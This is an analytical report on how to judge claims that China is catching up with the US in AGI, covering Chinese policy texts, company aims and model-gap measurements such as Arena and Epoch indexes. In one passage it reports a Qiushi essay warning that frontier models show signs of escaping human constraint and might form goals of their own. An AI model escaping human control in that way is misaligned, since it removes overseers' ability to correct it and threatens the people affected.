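# Judging Claims of AGI Catch-Up in the Rivalry Between the United States and China

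## The rivalry and what a claim to be catching up asserts

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. The Americans lead, but the size of their lead is disputed. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, and that estimates then fell to months and, in July 2026, to weeks. Washington limits chip sales to China partly to keep the lead large. The two countries' presidents discussed AI when they met in 2026.

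Claims that China is catching up affect sales and policy, and many of the people who make them want some of those effects. Chinese developers want to sell their models. American companies that oppose new restrictions argue that the rules would let China take the lead. Advocates of tighter chip controls cite the same Chinese models as a reason to restrict China's access to computing power further. The claims may still be true, but because of these motives, a government should work out what each speaker is asserting before it looks for evidence.

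### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and a loose one can make AGI look years closer than a strict one. A company can also lead the field without having AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its own employees. By that standard, no one has AGI yet, so "catching up on AGI" can only mean closing in on the companies nearest to it.

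Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond the best humans at nearly everything. Since September 2026 the word has also had an official use. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so an American official who mentions superintelligence may now mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

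A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Advanced chips perform these operations, which is why the United States and its allies have export controls that limit the sale to China of such chips and the machines that make them.

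A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and test it. Users of a closed model can reach it only through its owner's servers. Open weights are useful to analysts, who can examine the model without the developer's help. They also let users remove the safeguards, as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

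McGuire also describes distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and uses the answers as training data. American developers distill their own models to make smaller versions, but they forbid rivals to do so in their terms of service. The three leading American developers and the White House accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a massive scale. An ability copied this way is still an ability, but it reveals little about whether the follower could have developed it alone or could go further.

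### Who is involved

On the American side the leading developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are close behind them. On the Chinese side five names recur:

- DeepSeek, a startup known for getting strong results cheaply
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group, which makes Qwen
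- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which makes GLM
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which makes Doubao

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of labs in China.

The White House sets US policy, and the Commerce Department writes the export controls. In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction, and ministries, including the Ministry of State Security, also influence policy.

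Four organizations that test models matter most here. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are government bodies, and they worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are private. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a rival composite, the Intelligence Index. None of the four is Chinese, which gives Beijing a reason to discount results it dislikes, but a Chinese laboratory can repeat the tests when a model's weights are public.

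### A short chronology

- October 2022: Washington introduced its first controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a model that was more cost-effective than similar American ones, and the news wiped about $1 trillion off US technology stocks.
- 13 to 15 May 2026: Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing, the first trip to China by a US president in nine years, as Fudan University (2026) notes.
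- 16 July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3, and it published the weights later that month.
- 24 September 2026: Trump received Xi at the White House, and the two governments opened a dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).
- 23 October 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3.
- November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took first and second place in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).
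- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
- Early December 2026: Fable 5.2 stood at 65 on the Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47 in twelfth place, by the count of 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary whose title asks why American models have pulled ahead again.

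### Four claims in one sentence

"China is catching up on AGI" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The narrowest claim is that the best Chinese model can do today what the best American models do, or what they did some stated number of months ago. Testers can check much of this by giving released models from both countries the same tasks, but the result depends on which tasks they choose. On 9 October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding harder tasks and basing 60 percent of the total on private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train for. The best open-weight model, a Kimi model, had trailed the leader by 3 points under the old tests and trailed by 12 under the new ones. 祁 adds that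 it had ranked fourth in the world before the change.

A claim about speed is a claim that the gap is shrinking. Supporting it takes at least two measurements at different dates, so one test result is not enough, however good the test. The measurements also need a unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer. Suppose the leader gains one point a month for a year and two points a month after that, while the follower repeats every step exactly six months later. At the end of the year, the follower is 6 points behind. Six months later, it is 12 points behind but still six months behind in time. One analyst could correctly report that the follower is losing ground, and another that it is keeping pace. The gap in months, meaning the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now, is usually more useful to a government because it can be compared with the time needed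 to prepare a law or a defence.

The third claim is that a directed programme exists, meaning that someone in the state or a company has made AGI the goal and has committed money, chips and people to it. Test scores are little help in judging this claim, because dozens of companies competing for customers could reach the frontier with nobody directing them, and a directed programme could run for years without releasing anything. An analyst needs budgets, procurement records, chip allocations and official texts, and has to check whose position each one represents.

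The last element is the intention to overtake. A follower may not want to lead. Chow describes the Chinese strategy as "fast following", which makes sense for a company with less computing power because rivals pay for the failed experiments and the follower sells something nearly as good. To show that a developer intends to pass the leaders, an analyst would look for spending that is worthwhile only to a company trying to lead, such as large experiments on methods that no American company has shown to work. Speeches about leading the world are weak evidence because they require no such spending.

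American claims differ in the same way. The claim that the United States leads is about present ability and is easy to check on released models, while the claim that it will stay ahead is about speed of progress. An American company that warns of a Chinese programme to dominate AI needs evidence that the programme exists, which a table of rankings does not provide.

### How one claim passes for another

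The reception of Kimi K3 shows how easily the claims run together. In July 2026, shortly after its release, K3 ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) records. That was true, and it was a fact about present ability on one index. Within a week of the release Chow was writing in the *South China Morning Post* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". (The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, as the article discloses, and a new Alibaba model was part of the story.)

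K3's rank does not show how many months it trails the leaders, because it counts the models ahead of K3 rather than the time since the leaders passed K3's level. Rank also depends on release dates, since a follower ranks highest just after its own release and just before the leaders' next ones. By mid-September K3 had slipped to ninth because American companies had released newer models. A model can also rank well on a general index while being weak in a particular skill. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack tasks in tests by CAISI and AISI, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. McGuire summarizes the joint finding as a lag of about six months in that field.

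In the CFR interview, McGuire then goes further and treats K3 as evidence that China "is exploiting every avenue available" to stay six to eight months behind. The claim is now about a country's purpose rather than a Beijing startup's ability. McGuire cites White House allegations that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on distilled data. If the allegations are right, they explain how the company built the model, but K3 itself provides almost no evidence about whether anyone in the Chinese government directed the work.

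### Two ways to be wrong

A government can believe a claim that is false, or dismiss one that is true.

If a government believes a false claim that its rival is catching up, it responds to a threat that does not exist. It may let its own developers skip safety tests to save time, or give them favours they would not otherwise get. It may also restrict products that its own citizens find useful. This last concern prompted an open letter in July 2026, in which twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. The companies had an interest in the outcome, but the harm they described is real.

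Dismissing a true claim wastes time that could be spent preparing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) treats the gap as advance notice of when an ability will become available without the protections that the owner of a closed model can apply. In July 2026, AISI put that gap at four to seven months for cyberattack skills, and in December it judged that the gap had broadly held. On three simulated networks that AISI had built for models to attack, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. An official who had seen Chinese models drop out of the top ten and decided not to worry would have wasted the months in which hospitals and power companies could have prepared for the release of weights that nobody can recall once they are public.

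Beijing faces the same choice about American claims. According to ABC News, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that Claude and GPT could make it easier to find weaknesses in software and turn them into weapons. China spends too much on defence against those models if Chen's ministry overrates them, and leaves its networks exposed if the ministry underrates them.

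How sure a government must be before it acts on a claim depends on how the harm of acting on a false claim (B) compares with the harm of ignoring a true one (D). If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting does less harm on average when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means that p is greater than B / (B + D). If ignoring a true claim would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, a probability just above 10 percent is enough. The government should want more than 90 percent if acting on a false claim would do nine times as much harm.

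The numbers are rarely known this well, but the formula shows that B depends on the response, so the same claim can justify one response and not another. Repairing a hospital's software is useful even if no Chinese model ever threatens it, so B is small and weak evidence is enough. Waiving safety tests for an American developer on the grounds that China is about to overtake the United States could do great harm if that is false, so it requires much stronger evidence, including evidence about speed and intention that a ranking cannot provide.

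## Establishing what China's government and companies are trying to build

Many of the plans, speeches and funding notices that could reveal a directed AGI programme in China are public. Specialists who have read the same documents still reach opposite conclusions, partly because they translate one term differently and partly because they disagree about whose statements to treat as evidence.

### A term with two meanings

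Chinese researchers use the term 通用人工智能 for AGI, but it also covers general-purpose AI, meaning any system that can do many kinds of task, such as an ordinary chatbot. The first two characters, 通用, mean "general" or "for general use", and the other four mean "artificial intelligence". Always translating the term as "AGI" can make a plan to spread chatbots look like a plan to match the human mind, while always using "general-purpose AI" could hide a real AGI programme.

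The ambiguity became important in spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's roughly two dozen top leaders, called for the development of 通用人工智能. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had not used the term before. In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China is racing to AGI. The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI in the months after ChatGPT, so the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI. The Skeptic answers that a *People's Daily* article soon explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialized AI. The Skeptic's argument is stronger, because Party media often clarify major announcements this way and the article was about versatility rather than outthinking people.

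That explanation may not hold for later texts. In January 2026 the same newspaper published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI") (2026), a dialogue. The paper's commentator, Peng Fei, mentions the enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 and then turns to super AI as something separate, which makes "AGI" the natural translation of 通用人工智能 there.

The words around 通用 ("general") are usually the best guide to whether it refers to AGI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) quotes the record of a June 2025 meeting at which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) told its units to plan for both 通用 large models and industry-specific ones. Here 通用 means "not specialized". Johnson also describes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose Chinese name includes the full term 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence").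 BIGAI aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI by most definitions.

Johnson traces the goal to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which includes the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". A commenter on the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* cites an article arguing that "general-purpose" is a better translation than "general". Under either translation, a single phrase is weak evidence of what the government is trying to build.

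### Whose words count

Chinese official texts differ greatly in authority. From most to least binding, the ones that matter here are:

1. Politburo meetings and study sessions, including Xi's remarks at them
2. Five-year plans and the directives of the State Council, China's cabinet
3. Documents from ministries, the national planning agency and local governments
4. Party journals and newspapers
5. Speeches by company executives, which bind nobody in government

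A five-year plan ranks high because it shapes careers as well as budgets. Another LessWrong commenter notes that its priorities usually influence the criteria for promotion.

Lower-ranking bodies tend to give more detail than the Politburo, since a ministry has to state how many chips it will pay for. An analyst can therefore find out what a Politburo phrase means in practice by looking at how ministries act on it. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, MIIT made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that the projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, about 1 percent of the size of the largest American clusters of the time, and that the ministry grouped the subject with humanoid robots and the metaverse. Whatever the Politburo meant, the ministry did not take the statement as an order to build human-level AI quickly.

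### The case that Beijing is pursuing AGI

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, makes the fullest case. He says the Party has pursued both breakthroughs at the frontier and the spread of AI through the economy since 2017. At a Politburo session in 2018, Xi urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. The city of Beijing backed BIGAI in 2020, and in 2023 it issued measures for pooling computing power, testing general AI and "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions, and Shanghai named subfields of AGI in April 2025. That same month, Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI+" directive, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

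Johnson sees all this as part of the "new national system" (新型举国体制), a doctrine under which the state mobilizes ministries, laboratories and companies behind a technology it considers vital. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. On this view, spreading AI through factories pays for frontier work and justifies it politically, so it doesn't show that China is indifferent to AGI.

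The local evidence is the strongest part of the case, and China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, adds to it. The plan contains the sentence 探索通用人工智能发展路径. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates it as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is close to that of Beijing's municipal measures three years earlier, so Johnson seems to have been right that a local aim was moving into national policy.

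Johnson's reading of the AI+ directive is weaker. He writes that the directive "elevated AGI to the level of long-term national planning", but none of the passages he quotes from it contains the term. They concern intelligent devices, software agents, models for science and companies built around AI. Johnson calls such things "AGI-adjacent" or "applied AGI", but by that standard any government that promotes AI agents is pursuing AGI. He treats the June 2025 meeting at MIIT in the same way, although the officials were distinguishing general models from industry-specific ones.

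*Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looks instead at institutions and buildings, and finds that the state does fund people who are trying to build AGI. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second institute, led by Peking University, opened in the same zone in 2022. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also directs BIGAI.

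Zhu's group thinks a system cannot reach general intelligence by learning from text alone, and must also act in an environment, pursue values its makers have given it and learn from the results. Researchers call this approach embodiment. The group is therefore building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people based on data about individuals, groups and public services. City officials could use it to test policies and monitor crowd movements, while the AI learns from the same activity. The simulator had reached version 1.0 by October 2024, and in January 2025 China's main science foundation included related work in its guide for AGI research.

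This is a directed effort with a stated AGI goal, so it is false that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI. It is less clear how large the effort is. Wuhan's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip in American clusters at the time, delivers about one petaflop at the precision normally used for training, so the centre's capacity equalled roughly 400 H100s, and some 300 companies were also using it. The projected total for the whole city in 2025 was 75 times larger, but that covered all its computing centres, including one that mainly serves fields such as aerospace, genome sequencing and national defence. A new method might need less computing power than the American one. Hannas and colleagues show that the state is funding work on such a method, but not that it has committed much to it.

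### The case that Beijing mainly wants AI in use

By contrast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen manufacturing, health care, research and public services (Chan, 2026). He sees China running "several different AI races" at once, for efficient models, for wide adoption and for AI in physical machines such as robots and cars.

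Chan supports this partly by comparing spending. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These figures show that China is not matching the American effort, but they are poor evidence of what it wants. As Chan himself says, Chinese companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips. Those limits would keep their spending lower even if China badly wanted AGI.

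The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate has a better argument, because it concerns choices that China could have made differently. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. That was enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips went to many small, underused data centres. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a five-year programme worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion), spread across chips, data, robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. A government trying to reach AGI quickly would have concentrated both the chips and the money. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won on government policy, but warned that the evidence dated from early 2025 and the situation could change.

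The five-year plan of March 2026 is the best later test, since both sides can cite it as support. Three details favour Johnson's view. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's sentence on 通用人工智能 (AGI) the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo notes in the same collection that the planners also want to explore building very large computing clusters.

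But "explore" is a cautious verb. Trivium China suggests that Beijing either doubts that ever larger models are the only way to more general AI or does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. China's planners use stronger language for semiconductors and other bottlenecks, calling for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs", but give AGI only half a sentence. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* takes the priority to be broad deployment.

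Later statements from the planning agency, which has to carry out the plan, are consistent with this. In July 2026 one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, listed five lines of work on AI to 2030, none of which was AGI: independent innovation, user demand, cooperation across the industry, openness and safety (Yicai, 2026). The agency's list in November did not include AGI either. It said that practical applications should drive technical innovation, beginning with dangerous or exhausting work such as mining and disaster relief, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026).

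A June 2026 essay in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a Party journal, shows how the two ambitions can coexist. Yang Jianlei (2026) explicitly refuses to describe AI as a new kind of mind, arguing that people do not want it to be one independent of humans and that it should be a tool of production. Yang still wants China to lead in the technology. He complains that China is good at following and has left the founding ideas to the West, and he wants it to move "from following to leading" by a route that relies less on computing power.

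Judging by the documents up to November 2026, Chan describes the government's top priorities more accurately than Johnson does, though Johnson is right that AGI is one of its goals. The state is funding several lines of AGI research at moderate cost, which keeps the option open, but most of its effort goes into applications and chips.

American documents should get the same treatment. In either country, a slogan about dominance or a call for a project does not amount to an AGI programme. Chorzempa points out that the US government's AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A Chinese analyst who read that phrase as Johnson reads the AI+ directive would conclude that Washington was running an AGI programme, and could cite American calls for a Manhattan Project for AI as further proof.

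### What the companies want

The leaders of several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI," and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". But in the same period Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said that the best models were far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there.

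Liang's statement deserves more weight than most because he was not using the promise of AGI to raise money. In early 2025 DeepSeek had no outside investors, and its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, provided all its funding. The promise of AGI could still have helped with recruitment.

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has commercial reasons to talk about AGI. In early 2025 Wu called it the company's "ultimate goal" and defined it as AI that can do more than 80 percent of what humans can do. Wu reasoned that such a system would create the largest industry in the world, because wages make up half of the world's economic output. Johnson reports that by September Wu was calling AGI a certainty and had moved the ultimate goal to artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had also promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its capital spending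 in the previous decade. But a cloud company can rent out such equipment whether or not AGI arrives, so the investment does not prove that Wu believes the forecast.

Zhipu has described the most technically specific aim. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), its founder, Tang Jie, has spoken of research on superintelligence and of an "aim to lead the world", and the company now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Such a model would take over work that Zhipu's researchers do now, so the aim bears on whether a follower could overtake the leader. So far it is only an intention, stated by a company that recently sold shares to the public. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception, at least in words.

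Some staff at Chinese AI companies also believe they are in a race. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, predicted that AI would match him at this job within six months to a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes his reason for continuing, which is that other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed down. Liu also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and wants the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone. Competition and resentment are enough to explain his effort without an order from Beijing.

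Johnson cites DeepSeek's success and Wu's speech as signs that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary", but neither shows this. Officials can encourage a company, or put state funds into it as they have with Zhipu, because it exports software, lifts confidence in the economy or buys Chinese chips. After Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, the government's annual work report promoted large models, AI phones and AI computers, which are all applications. American forecasts do not commit the US government either. In early 2026, as Johanna Costigan recalls in DigiChina's collection, Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected something equivalent within one to two years, but both were speaking for their companies.

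### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

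An intelligence explosion usually means a process in which AI improves AI so fast that its abilities exceed human control. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The stronger translation fits the sentence better, because the sentence describes AI acquiring goals of its own during the process, which a boom in AI products would not cause.

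Observers disagree about how much the passage changes. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others regard it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. The rest of the essay supports the second view. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph about faked recordings, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan proposes safety research, firm limits that keep AI under human control, help for poorer countries, and international projects that begin with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings. The essay does not call for slowing development or set a goal of building AGI, and it criticizes export controls.

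*Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning word for word on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version of the essay. The editors evidently stood by the passage, but the shorter version is not an independent source for it because it comes from the same outlet.

Beijing's wider position had not moved much by then either. In September, when American warnings about extinction peaked, China dismissed them as "fearmongering", according to Catherine Thorbecke's opinion article in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the minister of state security listed six main risks that month, including a threat to the political regime. *Qiushi* added threats to human survival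 to the dangers that a Party author may discuss in a leading journal. A change of policy would show up higher in the ranking, in a Politburo statement or a State Council rule that used similar language and required somebody to act on it.

The essay does weaken one of the sceptics' arguments. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic claims that nobody in the leadership compound is "feeling the AGI", and the Believer replies that fear of catastrophe makes sense only for people who think very powerful AI is possible. After November 2026, it is harder to argue that the idea has not reached the Party's theorists. But they may take AGI seriously as a danger without wanting to build it.

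### What a centralized programme would look like

China has one technology effort that resembles a wartime project, which Chan describes as a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors. Analysts can compare China's AGI work with this program, since similar features should appear if the leadership decided to pursue AGI in the same way.

| Feature | In semiconductors | For AGI, up to early December 2026 |
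|---|---|---|
| A large dedicated budget | Observed: the third round of the state's "Big Fund" is worth $47 billion, by ChinaTalk's figures | Not observed. There are research grants and local subsidies, and the large funds cover AI in general |
| Pooled chips | Does not apply | Partly observed: planners are linking computing centres nationally and exploring very large clusters, but for all users |
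| A named leader | Observed: Huawei coordinates the chip factories and equipment makers, according to Chan | Not observed above the level of single institutes, such as Zhu Songchun's |
| Orders to companies | Observed: pressure on AI developers to use Chinese chips | Not observed |
| Restrictions on staff and publication | Not established | Publication remains open; restrictions on staff are not established |

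The evidence on the pooling of chips has changed more since ChinaTalk's debate than the evidence on any other item. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains that local governments built data centres nobody needed, and that the national computing network is meant to reduce this waste by sending work to the idle ones. That is reason enough to build the network, whatever Beijing thinks about AGI. The network would also make it easier to gather computing power for one project later, although chips in distant cities are much less useful for training a single large model than chips in one building.

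The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that Chinese leaders have not pressed developers about how they train models as they have about whose chips they use. A centralized programme would probably need secrecy, but the leading companies publish technical reports and release their models' weights, so any rival can benefit from their work. Restrictions on staff would be informative if they covered researchers at several competing companies at once, since one firm may limit travel or publication merely to protect its own secrets.

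Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A new budget line labelled 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence") might pay for hospital software, and a famous scientist with an impressive title might have little authority. The strongest sign would be an order that made Alibaba, ByteDance and their competitors hand over chips for one training project. Each company needs those chips to serve its own customers, so none would be likely to give them up unless the state insisted.

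## Measuring the gap from released models

Tests of released models show how far people in China have got towards building what their plans and speeches describe. In 2026, estimates of the gap based on such tests ranged from "effectively closed" to eight months. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Eleven weeks later, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

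K3 was a better model than V4 Pro, but that explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from the method. Measuring a gap in months takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of tasks and run models from both countries on them under the same conditions.
2. Combine each model's results into a single score.
3. Take the best Chinese score on a given date and find the day on which an American model first beat it.
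4. Count the months between that day and the given date.

The analyst has a choice to make at each step, and reasonable choices can move the answer by several months.

### Votes on Arena

Some of the lowest estimates of the gap draw on Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

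Only the difference between two ratings carries information. If the difference is d points, the higher-rated model should win this share of the votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 39 the share is about 56 percent, so visitors would still prefer the Chinese model's answer 44 times in 100.

Commentators also express the same lead as 2.7 percent, or 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction about which model wins, yet the lead would fall to 1.6 percent. The gap of around 3 percent that China Daily reported in October has the same flaw if it came from such ratings.

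Arena ratings can also put Chinese models ahead. In July K3 ranked first for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. It scored 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026). By the formula above, visitors should prefer K3's pages to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the broader text ranking, according to Axios.

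So in July there was no gap in making web pages that people like. That is weak evidence about other abilities, because visitors can see whether a page looks good and works, but few can tell whether its code is secure or whether a proof is correct.

### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses test results instead of votes. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains that the index needs many tests because the best models approach the maximum score on any one test within one to three years. Results from models that have taken several tests show how hard each test is relative to the others, so old and new models can be compared. The zero point is again arbitrary, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores exactly 150.

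Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in 2024, when a Chinese model beat GPT-4 14 months after its release. Because the average covers three years, it may be wrong for any particular day.

A second calculation covers January to May 2026 and compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since most leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points but a lag of only four months. These figures look inconsistent, because Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost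 seven months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts the open model as level with an older closed model if the open one comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. That rule is generous to the follower, and when Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

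The remaining difference probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in April 2026. The trend line for the frontier had passed that level at the end of August 2025, but no actual American model beat it until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Applying three rules to Epoch's September 2026 scores gives these lags on the day of release:

| When the American side counts as ahead | Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) |
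|---|---|---|
| When its trend line passed the Chinese score | 7.6 months | 5.1 months |
| When a higher-scoring model came out | 5.0 months | 4.4 months |
| When a clearly better model came out | about 4.3 months | about 2.8 months |

The last row approximates Epoch's 5 percent rule from the published error ranges. K3 probably trailed Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, even though their ranges overlap. K3 scored 157.3, with a range up to 159.7, and Fable 5's range starts at 159.3. The two models would be equal only if K3's score were much too low and Fable 5's were also much too high, which is unlikely.

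Jumps also make the result sensitive to small differences in score. In its comparison of the two countries, Epoch treats a difference of up to one point as a tie. K3 scored 1.22 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from March. If K3 had scored 0.22 points more, the two would have tied and the lag would have fallen from 4.4 months to 2.8. The uncertainty in K3's score is much larger than that, spanning about five points.

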